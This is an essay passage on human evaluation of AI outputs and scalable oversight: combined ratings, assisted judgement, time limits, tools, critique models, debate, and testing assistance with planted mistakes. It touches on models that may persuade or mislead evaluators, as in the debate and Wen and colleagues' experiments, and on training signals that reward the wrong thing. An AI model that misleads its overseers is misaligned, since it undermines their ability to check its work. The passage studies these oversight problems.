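For checkable facts, human judgement is at best a substitute for evidence. People still decide which question to ask and whether the test measures the right thing, but their opinion of the answer should carry no special weight. For personal taste, the reader's own judgement is the standard. A model can learn to predict what a reader likes, but its prediction is wrong if the reader disagrees.

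Expert work is the hardest case because it mixes fact and judgement. Whether a code summary is adequate depends partly on what the code does and partly on what a programmer needs to know. If a model came to understand this better than the raters, measuring its agreement with them would not show it. It would be more revealing to give programmers the summaries and see which ones help them fix a bug faster. But such tests are slow, and many kinds of expert work have no outcome this clear, so developers will often have to rely on experts whom the model may eventually surpass.

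A single response often raises several of these questions. A user who asks how to divide a parent's estate needs correct tax rules, a well-drafted letter, a suitable tone and fair treatment of a sibling. One overall rating combines all four. Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered people's overall ratings much less than refusals did, so training on such ratings might only weakly penalise a policy for getting the tax rules wrong. It would be better to have a program or specialist check the tax rules and to ask the family about tone and fairness.

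### Giving people help

For some questions, people are the right reference but cannot judge well without help, because a response may be too long to read carefully or too technical to follow. Assisted judgement gives them more time, tools, or a model that points out possible faults, but leaves the decision to them. Yang, Fu and colleagues expect in their survey that evaluators may need such help to find errors at all as tasks approach the limits of what experts can do.

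Assisted judgement relies on the fact that checking a suspected mistake is usually easier than finding it. The physicists had missed the errors in their own solutions, but they could confirm them once the model's different answers showed them where to look. This is what assisted judgement is supposed to achieve, though it was not a controlled trial.

The simplest way to help people judge better is to give them more time. Before any reinforcement learning, Wen and colleagues' evaluators misjudged 41% to 43% of answers about the stories, compared with 50% for guessing. The correct answers came from other people who had read the same stories without a time limit. The two groups' tasks differed, since the evaluators also saw a model's argument, but three minutes was clearly too little for a story of about 5,000 tokens.

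Tools improve human judgement only if people use them well. The programming evaluators could run the code, but in a pilot study they wrote an average of just 2.4 simple tests per program. They still misjudged 31.3% of the programs the model wrote before reinforcement learning.

People who get help from a model may simply accept what it tells them. Tamber and colleagues designed their annotation process to limit this risk. Annotators recorded their own verdict and reasons before they saw an AI-written summary of the information in each message. The summary made no judgement about privacy. Annotators could then revise their answers, for example if they had overlooked a sentence.

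Another approach is to have two models argue opposite sides while a person decides. Chandna and colleagues note that the judges in an earlier study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had several sources of information for checking the arguments. The reward models in Wen and colleagues' experiment had only one argument and no story to check it against. Whether persuasive models help or mislead a judge may therefore depend on whether the judge can test what they say.

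*Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested how well people check labels that a model has already filled in. They corrected significantly fewer mistakes when they also had to supply the right label for each one they reported, apparently because of the extra work. People with a favourable view of AI let more errors through, while those with a negative view more often changed labels that were already correct. Bonus payments for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

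Developers therefore need to test the assistance. They can plant known mistakes in some responses, have one group of people judge the responses with the assistance and another without it, and count the mistakes each group finds. They also need to count false alarms, because a model that criticised every sentence would lead people to every planted mistake but also cause them to report mistakes in correct sentences.
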